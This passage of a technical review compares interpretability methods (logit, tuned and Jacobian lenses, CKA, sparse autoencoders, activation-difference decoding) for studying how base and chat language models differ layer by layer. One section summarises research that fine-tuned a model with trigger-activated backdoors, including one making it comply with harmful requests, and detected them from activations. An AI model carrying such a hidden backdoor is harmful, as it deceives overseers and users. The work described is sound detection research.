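Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate step that it doesn't write. In one example, it reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments of words before about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onward, which kept "Mars" lower in the ranking at the layers where it appeared.

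A tuned lens may use early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, and then output the most likely token of that kind at every layer. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best and the tuned lens worst. The tuned lens recovered almost none of them in two of the sets, where the token at the chosen position was followed by a period or a line break.

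The Jacobian lens's inventors also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens picks out. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of words, but the inventors ran the tests themselves, and the tests were designed around what the lens is meant to find.

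The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on how well they predict the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens predicted it best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The Jacobian lens is therefore a poor choice for measuring a convergence gap. It is better suited to finding concepts that are present in one model's middle layers but not in the other's.

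The tuned lens has a more basic problem in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the added vector b_l, the tuned lens's readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The matrix had learned to do almost nothing, and the improvement came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every input. A lens can lower its average loss this way by predicting common words, without extracting any more from the text.

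This complicates a result by Gupta and colleagues. Using the tuned lens on four base models, they found that early layers mostly "guess" very common tokens, which later layers replace. In Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only about a third of the time in the final predictions. These guesses could come from the lens itself, so Gupta and colleagues tested for that in two ways.

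First, they averaged each token's probability over many prompts, and found that the tuned lens gave common tokens about as much probability as the final layer did. I don't find this reassuring on its own, because training pushes the lens's average prediction towards the model's, and b_l alone could do much of that. I find the second test more convincing. They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that training did far less to make the lens favour it. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. But this test covers only one token, and doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the vector at each position.

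Their activation-patching experiment gives better evidence for the tuned lens's readings in the middle layers. They took the vector at one layer while the model was labelling a review as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens reached that point later than the change in the model's answers, because tokens such as "neutral" and lowercase versions of the letters stayed near the top. The lens can therefore show roughly when a task's answer format is fixed, but requiring all the permitted answers to rank at the top can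 give the wrong layer if a few other tokens also rank highly.

### One decoder for both models, or one each

A researcher with a base and a chat model can fit a lens to each, or fit one lens and use it on both. Some algebra shows what is at stake. With tuned lenses, the difference between the two translated vectors at layer l is

(A_chat h_chat + b_chat) − (A_base h_base + b_base)

which equals

A_base (h_chat − h_base) + (A_chat − A_base) h_chat + (b_chat − b_base)

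The first term comes from the models' vectors, and the other two come from the lenses. If both models use the base lens, the last two terms vanish. With separate lenses, the difference in the decoded predictions combines all three.

Suppose post-training left everything up to layer 10 unchanged, so the two models have identical vectors there. At the end of the prompt, the base model will eventually predict "The" and the chat model "Sure". Each tuned lens learns to predict its own model's final output. If the vector shows that a question has just ended, the base lens can learn to turn that into "The" and the chat lens into "Sure". Suppose the raw lens gives both tokens the same logit, the base lens raises "The" by 2, and the chat lens raises "Sure" by 2. The base readout then gives "The" a probability of 0.88 and "Sure" 0.12, and the chat readout gives the reverse. The JS divergence between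 the readouts is 0.33 out of a possible 0.69, even though the models are identical at this layer.

This prediction follows from how the lens is trained. Gurnee and colleagues found skipping ahead within one model, which makes the prediction plausible, but their comparison of lenses doesn't test it on a pair of models. If it holds, separate tuned lenses will tend to place the divergence too early, because a change that post-training made only in the last few layers can affect the lens for every earlier layer.

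Using a separate Jacobian lens for each model causes a related problem, because the same layer-10 vector can decode differently when only layer 28 has changed. J_chat includes the average effect of the chat model's later layers, and J_base includes that of the base model's. The difference may still be useful, since it describes what the vector would tend to make each model say, but it doesn't show that the models differ at layer 10.

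Separate lenses can also hide a difference between the models. For example, post-training might move some information to a different direction at layer 15, while the chat model's later layers adapt and still produce the same word. Each lens learns the right translation for its own model, so both show that word. This result is correct if the question is when the prediction becomes available, but it doesn't reveal that post-training changed layer 15.

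A shared lens avoids the first kind of error because identical vectors must give identical readouts, provided that both also go through the same normalization and unembedding. But it relies on the two models using the same coordinates. If the chat model's coordinates have shifted, the base lens will translate its vectors badly. This tends to increase the chat model's measured distance to its own final prediction and widen the convergence gap. Using the chat lens on both models tends to increase the base model's distance instead, which narrows the gap.

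A shared base lens can also miss mechanisms that post-training added. If the chat model's later layers learned to turn some direction into a refusal, and the base model didn't use that direction, nothing in fitting the lens to the base model would lead it to decode the direction as "sorry" or "can't".

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a shared decoder to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have several backdoors, decoded the differences between the fine-tuned and original models, and checked how highly words describing the hidden behaviour ranked. All the fitted lenses came from the original model. For differences in the weights, the Jacobian lens improved the typical layer's ranking in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking combined over all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.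 The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings.

For differences in activations, which are closer to the comparison here, both lenses helped reveal a fixed reply or a favoured topic, but neither helped with the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. A more elaborate base-model lens therefore does not necessarily give a clearer view of what fine-tuning changed.

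Gurnee and colleagues compare base and post-trained models by applying the Jacobian lens "identically to both". This could mean that they used the same matrix for both models or that they computed a separate matrix for each with the same procedure, and those two comparisons would answer different questions.

### The Vicuna transfer test

Belrose and colleagues tested how well a base model's tuned lens works on its chat model. They compared three decoders on Vicuna 13B, whose base model is LLaMA 13B: a tuned lens fitted to Vicuna, the translators from a tuned lens fitted only to LLaMA followed by Vicuna's unembedding, and the logit lens. They fitted both tuned lenses on part of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, and evaluated the decoders on other RedPajama text and on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

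The transferred lens did much better than the logit lens. On RedPajama, its KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of Vicuna's own lens. On the conversations, the two tuned lenses did not differ significantly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* concludes that fine-tuning has little effect on the representations the tuned lens uses, and that practitioners may not need a new lens for each fine-tuned model.

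That seems a reasonable conclusion from one pair for reading a single chat model. But when comparing two models, an error of 0.3 bits per byte, the figure for the worst layer, may not be small. In the survey of 66 pairs described earlier, the final outputs of fine-tuned models and their parents differed by a median of 0.40 bits per byte. The error from borrowing a lens could therefore be about as large at that layer as the effect under study, although the two figures come from different models and texts and can't be compared closely.

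The result on conversations is more encouraging, since that is where a chat model should differ most from its base. But both lenses were trained on RedPajama rather than on conversations, and a Vicuna lens trained on conversations might do better than the borrowed one. The score is also an average over all tokens, most of which the two models predict alike, so a borrowed lens could score well and still fail where they differ, such as at the first token of a refusal.

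### A procedure for a pair

Since each choice of decoder has its own error, the practical course is to use several and see which results survive.

1. Give both models the same token IDs and decode every layer with the raw lens, using each model's own normalization and unembedding. This needs no training, and it is most reliable in the last layers.

2. Fit a tuned lens to each model on the same text with the same settings. Include some conversations, and keep other text aside for evaluation. Then fit each lens again with more steps and a different random order of the text. A chat lens that is still improving will exaggerate the chat model's distance to its own final prediction, because that distance is essentially what the fitting reduces.

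3. Decode each model's vectors with both lenses:

| | Base lens | Chat lens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's vectors | Base model, own lens | Base model, borrowed lens |
| Chat model's vectors | Chat model, borrowed lens | Chat model, own lens |

For this step, put one model's normalization and unembedding after both lenses, and repeat with the other's. The difference between the cells in a column then comes only from the vectors. The difference between the cells in a row comes only from the lenses, because the vectors are the same. If the row difference at layer 12 is as large as the column difference, an apparent divergence there with separate lenses could come entirely from the decoders. (Swapping the output heads is also an experiment in its own right, which a later section covers.)

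4. Replace the vectors at each layer with their average over many positions, and decode that. If a lens's readout hardly changes, the lens is mostly reporting its constant b_l, as in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. Such a layer can't show where the two models diverge.

5. Report the curves for every combination, and say whether the sign of the difference, its size and the layer where it crosses the threshold stay the same. Zhou gives both raw and tuned results for six pairs. If a gap appears with the raw lens and disappears with separate tuned lenses, either the chat model held the same prediction in other coordinates or its lens skipped ahead to the ending. The borrowed lens can help to tell these apart. A base lens has not learned the chat model's endings, so if it too brings the chat model's readout close to its final prediction, skipping ahead is a less likely explanation.

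## Comparing the activations themselves

Researchers can avoid choosing a decoder by comparing the vectors directly. They run both models on the same text, record the residual stream at one layer, and measure how similar the two sets of vectors are. But common measures respond to different kinds of change, so a layer can look almost unchanged by one measure and very different by another.

### What cosine, mean shift and CKA ignore

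Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the base vector and the chat vector, so it ignores their lengths. It may also be high when the two models share nothing specific to a text. Suppose every vector at some layer contains the same component of length 10, and each text adds a part of length 2 at right angles to it. If the base model's part for a text is also at right angles to the chat model's part, the cosine is still 100/104, or about 0.96. Real models can have outsized components too, like the two dimensions in Pythia 12B mentioned earlier. The cosine between unrelated texts in the same model would be a useful baseline.

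The mean shift is the distance between the two models' average vectors:

mean shift = |average of c − average of b|

Here b and c are the base and chat models' vectors at one layer, and the averages run over all texts. The mean shift can be zero or any positive number. It is in the same units as the activations, so it tends to be larger where the vectors are longer. Changes that cancel out don't affect it, so if post-training moves half of the vectors one way and the other half equally far the opposite way, the mean shift is zero.

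Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges a set of texts:

1. Subtract the model's average vector from the vector for each text.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of texts. For N texts this gives an N-by-N table, K, which shows which texts the model represents in similar ways.
3. Do the same for the other model, and compute the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers.

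CKA = Σ K_b(i,j) K_c(i,j) / √( Σ K_b(i,j)² × Σ K_c(i,j)² )

CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. It stays the same if all of one model's vectors are rotated together, rescaled by the same factor, or shifted by the same vector. Ignoring rotation is helpful if post-training has changed a layer's coordinates but not what the layer represents. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the texts differ most, because long vectors produce large dot products.

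An invented example with three texts and two-number vectors shows how far the measures can disagree. The base model's vectors are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), and the chat model's are the same vectors after one change.

| Change | Average cosine | Mean shift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every vector | 1 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Rotate every vector by 90° | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Add (1, 1) to every vector | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1 |
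| Give each text another text's vector | 0.47 | 0 | 0.70 |

The first three changes don't affect CKA. In the last row, the chat model has mixed up all three texts, but the average vector is the same, so the mean shift is zero. CKA is still 0.70 there because, with only three texts, the two tables can't differ much.

### Similarity by depth in OLMo 2

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied these measures to Mistral 7B and to the 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2. They chose these models because the developers had released versions with supervised fine-tuning but no other post-training. Many chat models also go through preference or reinforcement learning, so the results cover only the first part of ordinary post-training.

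The texts came from the test sets of seven benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths), IFEval (instruction following), HumanEval (code), MT-Bench (conversation), ToxiGen (toxic language) and WikiText (encyclopedia articles). The paper gives a sample size of 1,000 texts per benchmark for measures that use one vector per text, and 100 for token-level measures. The token-level measures cover only MMLU, GSM8K, WikiText and IFEval. To get one vector per text for CKA, the researchers averaged the vectors of all its tokens.

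In OLMo 2 32B, which has 64 layers, CKA between the base and fine-tuned models stays above 0.98 until about layer 56 and falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The paper also reports a mean shift that stays below 1 for most of the network and rises to over 12 in the last five layers. However, it says the shift is flat for 35 of 40 layers, so the mean-shift numbers may come from a smaller model.

A CKA of 0.94 is still high, although Zhao, Gong and colleagues call the fall a sharp drop. Even at the last layer, the two models arrange the texts in nearly the same way. Averaging over tokens also makes a high value more likely, because a change at one position hardly affects the average of a long text. CKA could therefore stay close to 1 even if the two models began a reply in completely different ways.

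The mean shift is harder to judge because the vectors get longer near the end. In both the base and fine-tuned models, the spectral norm, which measures how far the set of vectors extends along its longest direction, rises to over 500 in roughly the last fifth of the layers. If the vectors grew twelvefold, a shift that stayed at 2% of their length would also grow twelvefold. Dividing the mean shift by the average vector length at each layer would remove this effect.

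A difference between the vectors at a late layer can also come from weight changes in earlier layers, since the difference at layer 60 includes whatever the first 59 layers did differently. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned the models themselves and measured how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo 2 13B, the weights changed throughout the network, by about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one.

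The late drop in CKA coincides with the layers where the prediction becomes readable. When the researchers used each layer of the 32B model to predict the next token directly, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose to over 60% on MMLU within the last 14. Small differences between the models' predictions could easily begin to affect the vectors in these last layers.

But the layers that differ most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. In another experiment, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training only one of the middle fifths of OLMo 2 7B's layers gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for training every layer. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer. These results suggest that a similarity curve is a poor guide to where a model learns a new skill.

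### Three groups of layers in Llama 2

An earlier study placed the most important change in the middle of the network. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on instructions for more than 60 language tasks, such as translation and summarization, and a separate copy for each task. They then used CKA to compare the base model and the multi-task model with each single-task model, using the vectors at the last token of the instruction.

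The base model's similarity to the specialists generally declined with depth. The multi-task model followed a different pattern, which Zhao, Ziser and Cohen divide into three groups of layers:

- In layers 1 to 9, the "shared" layers, it was less similar to many of the specialists than the base model was. The researchers infer that these layers hold general representations used across tasks.
- In layers 10 to 15, the "transition" layers, it became highly similar to all the specialists.
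- In layers 16 to 32, the "refinement" layers, it stayed similar to them, though somewhat less so.

Two other analyses support the finding of a change in the middle layers. From the transition layers onward, the multi-task model's vectors clustered more distinctly by type of task than the base model's did. Accounting for 99% of their variance also took more dimensions.

This is compatible with the OLMo 2 results because the OLMo 2 study uses CKA to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, while the Llama 2 study uses it to compare each model with a set of specialists. Token position also matters because the last token of an instruction comes just before the model has to act on it, which makes a difference in how the models represent the task easier to detect there than in an average over the whole text.

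The three groups are best treated as an early description of one model. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen trained with LoRA, which may not change a model the same way as full fine-tuning, and they used standard language tasks instead of open-ended chat. They could no longer identify any transition layers on seven tasks left out of training.

A one-day experiment, *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, compared the same base model with its released chat version and also found a change around layer 11. It computed a vector for each trait, such as sycophancy, by subtracting the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. The cosine between the two models' vectors started near 1, fell, and for some traits rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11. Subtracting removes whatever all the answers share, so these cosines aren't inflated in the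 way described above. The result is rough and comes from only one pair of models.

### Whether chat training creates new features

CKA and cosine similarity reduce a whole layer to one number, which doesn't show what has changed. Researchers can look for the changes with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as Python code. If a dictionary learned from the base model also approximates the chat model's activations well, the chat model may be using mostly the same features.

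In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on six pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base models, allowing 100 features per activation, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the models' depth. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on those conversations added another 2–3%, so post-training made less difference than the text did. Neither switch made much difference in the Qwen models, perhaps because their base models had already been trained on many conversations.

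Earlier researchers had attributed this success to the similarity of the two models' activations, but Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity doesn't fully explain it. On identical web text, the cosine between the base and chat vectors fell below 0.9 at 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across the models). These figures don't show the late divergence found in OLMo 2, but the deepest layers tested are only three quarters of the way through the models, and in OLMo 2 32B, CKA starts to fall about 88% of the way through.

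They then examined the tokens with a cosine below 0.9. The base dictionary still approximated the chat vectors better than the base model's own vectors did, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. But the two models activated only some of the same features. The number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share roughly 18 to 67.

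Galichin and colleagues describe the effect of chat training as "feature drift", meaning that it mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. They also tested this idea on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Features from the base dictionary that responded to harmful requests in the chat model helped control whether that model refused.

Their evidence shows that the old features remain useful, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of new ones. A base dictionary has no entry for a feature that only the chat model has, so it must approximate it with others. Dictionaries trained on the chat models left about 9% less variance unexplained. New features could account for part of that difference, but so could the training text, because the chat dictionaries learned from conversations and the base dictionaries from web pages. The low overlap is also partly due to selection,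 because the researchers measured it only at tokens where the vectors differed.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Instead of decoding each model separately, a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's and decode what is left. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this the Activation Difference Lens. It begins with 10,000 ordinary pretraining texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Both models read them, and the researchers record the middle layer's vectors at the first five tokens. At each position j, they then compute

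d_j = average of (fine-tuned vector − original vector)

They interpret d_j in three ways. The first is the logit lens. The second, Patchscope, inserts d_j into the model while it reads a prompt that repeats a few words, and records which word the model predicts next. The third, steering, adds d_j to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated questions.

Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 models that researchers had trained on a narrow subject, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others to give bad advice or play a word-guessing game. Depending on the model and type of training, about 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the subject. For a model trained on false cake-baking tips, the top tokens included "Culinary". When the researchers steered that model and asked it for a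 joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a cake-baking method.

They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to determine what each model had been trained on. When it could ask the models up to five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the Activation Difference Lens did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

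Most of these tests compare a chat model with a further fine-tuned version of it, rather than with its base model. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the original chat model with its base model, so the difference also included ordinary chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The narrow training was evidently easier to read than the much broader chat training before it.

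Minder and colleagues also compared base models with their ordinary chat versions in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found no clear trace of chat training in the decoded tokens or in steering. The only exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven Chinese tokens with meanings such as "on this basis" counted as relevant. The researchers didn't have the real training data and used another chat dataset as a stand-in, so they couldn't check whether those phrases were common in the real data.

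This is probably because chat training covers too many subjects to leave one constant trace in the activations. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes a little on every input. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. An average over unrelated text would also miss a change that appears only on certain inputs, such as harmful requests.

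### How a small difference can be readable

Two models' activations can be very similar overall and still have a readable difference in the middle layers. Suppose the base model's vector has a length of 100, and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine between the two models' vectors is then 0.999. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every text's activation, CKA is exactly 1, because subtracting the averages removes that vector. The Activation Difference Lens decodes this constant vector, while the mean shift gives only its length.

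The Activation Difference Lens discards the length of the difference between activations. The logit lens normalizes the difference before the unembedding, which scales a short vector up to the standard size. For Patchscope and steering, the researchers rescale the difference to the typical length of an activation and search for a strength that gives coherent results. A difference of 5% and one of 50% in the same direction would therefore decode to the same words. The words can indicate what the difference is about but not how much it affects the model.

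Minder and colleagues tested the effect separately on models trained on false facts. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along d_j with the base model's part. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The constant vector had therefore helped all three models predict their narrow training data, while making two of them worse at predicting ordinary text.

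The best depth for the Activation Difference Lens also depends on how it is used. In tests at four depths in two models, the decoded tokens became more relevant towards the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle. A difference in the middle layer can influence many later computations, while a difference at the end acts almost directly on the next token.

For an ordinary chat model, it may be more productive to look at the difference at each token before averaging. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version at layer 13 of 26. They found features connected with roleplay, uncertainty and attempts to get around safety training. To test another feature, they combined the base model's layers up to 13 with the chat model's later layers. When this hybrid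 continued the greeting "I'm here to help with any questions", it wrote "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding the feature at layer 13 reduced this to 2%, with phrases like "you have" or "you might" mostly appearing instead. The project lasted two weeks and they call the findings preliminary, but the results suggest that ordinary chat training leaves interpretable differences halfway through the network.

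## When each model settles on its next token

The activations of a base model and its chat version stay similar through most of the network, but this similarity doesn't show how early each model settles on its final token. Zhou measured how far each model was from its own final prediction at each layer. In all six pairs, the chat model stayed farther from its final prediction until later in the network. This is the most direct evidence available on settling, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the input text.

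### Six pairs in their usual formats

The models have 27 to 36 layers. In the main comparison, Zhou gave the base models plain text and the chat models text in their own chat templates. Zhou decoded every layer with a tuned lens, at 164,000 to 1.38 million token positions per model, and averaged the distances at each layer. Across the six families, the average distance is larger for the chat model than for the base model through much of the network.

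The two models in a pair can't have read identical text, because their position counts differ. Mistral's base model has 1.38 million positions and its chat model has 501,000. The paper's appendix explains that replies differ in length when the models generate freely, and describes a separate replay experiment that removes this difference. The main curves therefore show how the models behave in ordinary use. A gap between the curves could come from the weights, the template or the words in the text. Word choice matters because rare words tend to settle later than common ones.

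### Confident predictions look farther away

A chat model can also seem to settle later just because its final prediction is more confident. Suppose a middle layer gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the final layer gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the KL divergence from the middle layer to the final one is 0.14 nats. If the final layer gives them 0.97 and 0.03, the divergence is 1.08 nats, even though the middle layer is the same.

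These final probabilities are close to those of a real model before and after post-training. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3 7B. They mainly studied whether skipping or repeating layers improves a model's answers, but they also recorded the unmodified model's confidence on 980 general-knowledge questions. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6.

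The last column below applies the two-token calculation to each confidence value. It isn't a measurement from the study.

| OLMo-3 7B checkpoint | Median confidence | Accuracy | KL from an even split (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.58 | 49% | 0.01 |
| Base model | 0.75 | 53% | 0.14 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.97 | 60% | 1.08 |
| After preference training | 0.98 | 60% | 1.38 |
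| After reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 60% | 1.79 |

Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points from the base model to the final chat model, while median confidence went almost to 1. In SmolLM3 3B, median confidence similarly rose from 0.64 in the base model to 0.91 in the final chat model. Some of the increase probably comes from the prompt, because Štefánik and colleagues gave the pretraining and base checkpoints a plain prompt and the later checkpoints a chat template. SmolLM3's base model had particular trouble with the required answer format and got only 20% of the questions right.

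These figures describe answers to exam questions, and a median for answers can't be applied to every token of a conversation, but they show how large the problem could be. In the two-token example, going from the base model to the first post-trained checkpoint adds 0.94 nats to the distance with no change in the middle layer. A late gap of that size would be hard to interpret without a control for confidence.

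### Matching positions by how they end

As a control, Zhou matched positions where the two models end with similar confidence, entropy and lead for the top token, and dropped positions that had no counterpart. At least 79.6% of the positions remained, and the averages of the three properties then differed by at most 0.057 standard deviations.

With these positions, the chat models' late-layer distance exceeded the base models' by 0.425 nats under the raw logit lens (interval 0.356 to 0.493) and 0.762 nats under the tuned lens (0.709 to 0.814). A layer typically gives its top tokens more probability than the final prediction does, and these gaps mean that the ratio between the two probabilities is typically about 1.5 times as large in the chat model as in the base model under the raw lens, and about 2.1 times as large under the tuned lens.

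Differences in final confidence therefore can't account for the whole gap. The tuned-lens result also makes it less likely that the chat models just store their predictions in different coordinates in the late layers, because each tuned lens can correct for that. Why the tuned lens gives the larger gap is less clear. It may remove more of the base model's distance than the chat model's. An undertrained chat lens would also widen the gap, and the paper doesn't report how well each lens fits held-out text.

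Two endings can match on all three properties but favour different tokens, so the matched gap may include both cases where the chat model takes longer to reach a token that the base model would also choose and cases where it settles on a different token.

### Measuring movement between layers

Zhou reports two more measures that don't use the final distribution as a reference. The first is the JS divergence between neighbouring layers of the same model, which measures how much the prediction still changes from one layer to the next. It was 0.052 higher in the chat models (0.048 to 0.057). The second counts how often the top-ranked token still changes in later layers. The chat models had 0.203 more of these changes per position (0.190 to 0.215), or about one extra change every five positions.

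These results are useful because they don't depend on how KL divergence behaves when a model's final distribution is very confident. A model could have a large KL divergence while its top token stays the same from the middle of the network onward, but its count of top-token changes over those layers would be zero. The chat models do change their top token more often in the later layers.

But these measures include the last layer, so they depend partly on the final prediction. If the base and chat models have the same distribution at layer 20, and the chat model's final distribution is farther from it, the chat model's distribution will tend to change more over the remaining layers. In the invented example with "Paris", "The" and "Sure", the chat model's top token changes once after layer 24 and the base model's never changes, entirely because their final predictions differ.

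Zhou's paper doesn't establish whether the base and chat models' decoded predictions agree in the middle layers. In the methods section, Zhou describes the endpoint-free checks as comparing the two models' distributions at the same layer, on identical token histories, but the results and tables don't include that comparison. Both reported statistics follow one model from layer to layer, and the paper then subtracts the base model's value from the chat model's.

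### The gap depends on who wrote the text

The replay experiment controls for the differences in text and template. For each prompt in four of the six families, Zhou had the chat model write one continuation, then ran it through the base model as plain text and through the chat model with and without its template. A second version used continuations written by the base model. All distances come from the raw logit lens, and the table shows how much larger the chat model's late-layer distance is than the base model's, in nats.

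| Text | Chat model's input | All positions | Matched on final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-written | With template | +1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | +0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) |
| Chat-written | Plain text | +0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) | +0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) |
| Base-written | With template | +0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | +0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) |
| Base-written | Plain text | +0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) | +0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) |

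On chat-written text, the gap remains when both models read identical replies, so differences in the length and wording of the replies can't explain it. Removing the template shrinks the 1.181-nat gap by 0.632 nats, or slightly more than half.

Zhou argues that the result with the template should count as the main one, since developers train and release chat models to work with a template, and plain text is unfamiliar input for the models. That is reasonable for studying how a chat model behaves in use, but the plain-text rows are the better comparison for studying what the new weights do with the same input. After matching, those rows leave a gap of 0.202 nats on chat-written text, equivalent to overrating the favoured tokens by about 1.2 times as much as the base model does.

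Matching the two models so that their final predictions are about equally sharp reduces the gap in when they settle on chat-written text by more than half in both formats. This fits the evidence on confidence from OLMo-3 and SmolLM3.

On base-written text, matching removes almost all of the gap. With the template, the remaining gap is 0.025 nats, and its interval includes both zero and 0.2 nats, but not the 0.548 found on chat-written text. The plain-text result is more precise. The upper end of its interval is 0.064, well below the 0.202 for the same comparison on chat-written text.

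These two numbers call for caution because, after matching on base-written text, the models' final predictions still differed by up to 0.155 standard deviations on one of the matched properties, more than Zhou's preset limit. Zhou therefore treats the base-written replay only as a stress test in which the unmatched gap keeps the same sign. But the paper's summary that the gap survives both endpoint matching and template replay is too broad. The gap survives the two together when the chat model wrote the text, but the matched estimate is close to zero when the base model wrote it.

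Chat models settle on their next token at a later layer when the text resembles their own replies, especially when it uses their own template. The available evidence doesn't support the broader claim that post-training delays every prediction by a fixed amount.

The text could matter this much for at least two reasons. Chat-written replies contain more places where a chat model produces something the base model wouldn't, such as an opening greeting or an answer organized as a list. Text from a base model may have few such places. It can also be repetitive, and both models may predict repeated text easily at an early layer. Replaying human-written answers would help separate these explanations.

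### Evidence from early exit

Measuring when a model settles is useful for early exit, a technique that saves computation by stopping at a middle layer if that layer already has the right prediction. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well recent models suit this technique in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. They had the models greedily generate answers to 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks, covering science, school maths, code and general knowledge. At each layer, they applied the model's output head and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting logits and the final ones.

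One experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruction-tuned model's logits came to resemble its final logits at a later layer than the base model's did. Qwen3-4B is also among Zhou's six pairs, so a second team has now found later settling in the instruction-tuned model using a different measure, but this doesn't extend the result to another model family.

Cosine similarity has one advantage over KL divergence. If post-training doubled all of the final logits, the model would become more confident and KL distances would grow, but cosine similarity would stay the same, so that simple kind of increase in confidence can't produce the delay. However, cosine similarity counts every token in the vocabulary, including tens of thousands with almost no chance of being next. Wei and colleagues also didn't match the endings or use a tuned lens, so a prediction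 represented in other coordinates would look like one that hadn't formed yet.

They attribute the delay to instruction tuning directly optimizing the model's final output. This is a weak explanation for a difference between base and chat models, because ordinary pretraining also directly optimizes the final output. Their own results on Pythia 12B suggest that later settling may partly come from more training of any sort. As pretraining went on, the similarity between middle and final layers fell, and by the last checkpoint the middle layers formed a long stretch of low similarity. Giving a base model some extra pretraining on ordinary text and comparing it with the chat model would test this.

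Base models don't settle especially early either. To find the most that early exit could save, Wei and colleagues used an unrealistic rule that requires knowing each layer's similarity to the final logits in advance. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.18% of its layers before accuracy fell by more than their 5% limit. Llama 2 7B, an older model, could skip 4.69%. Thus, even where a base model and its chat version differ, both finish most of their predictions near the end, at least when read without translation.

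### What post-training adds before the reply begins

The Jacobian lens can pick out the concepts present in the middle layers, though it is poorly suited to measuring when a model settles on its next token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers used it to compare a production Claude model with its base model. They chose prompts to which both models give similar replies.

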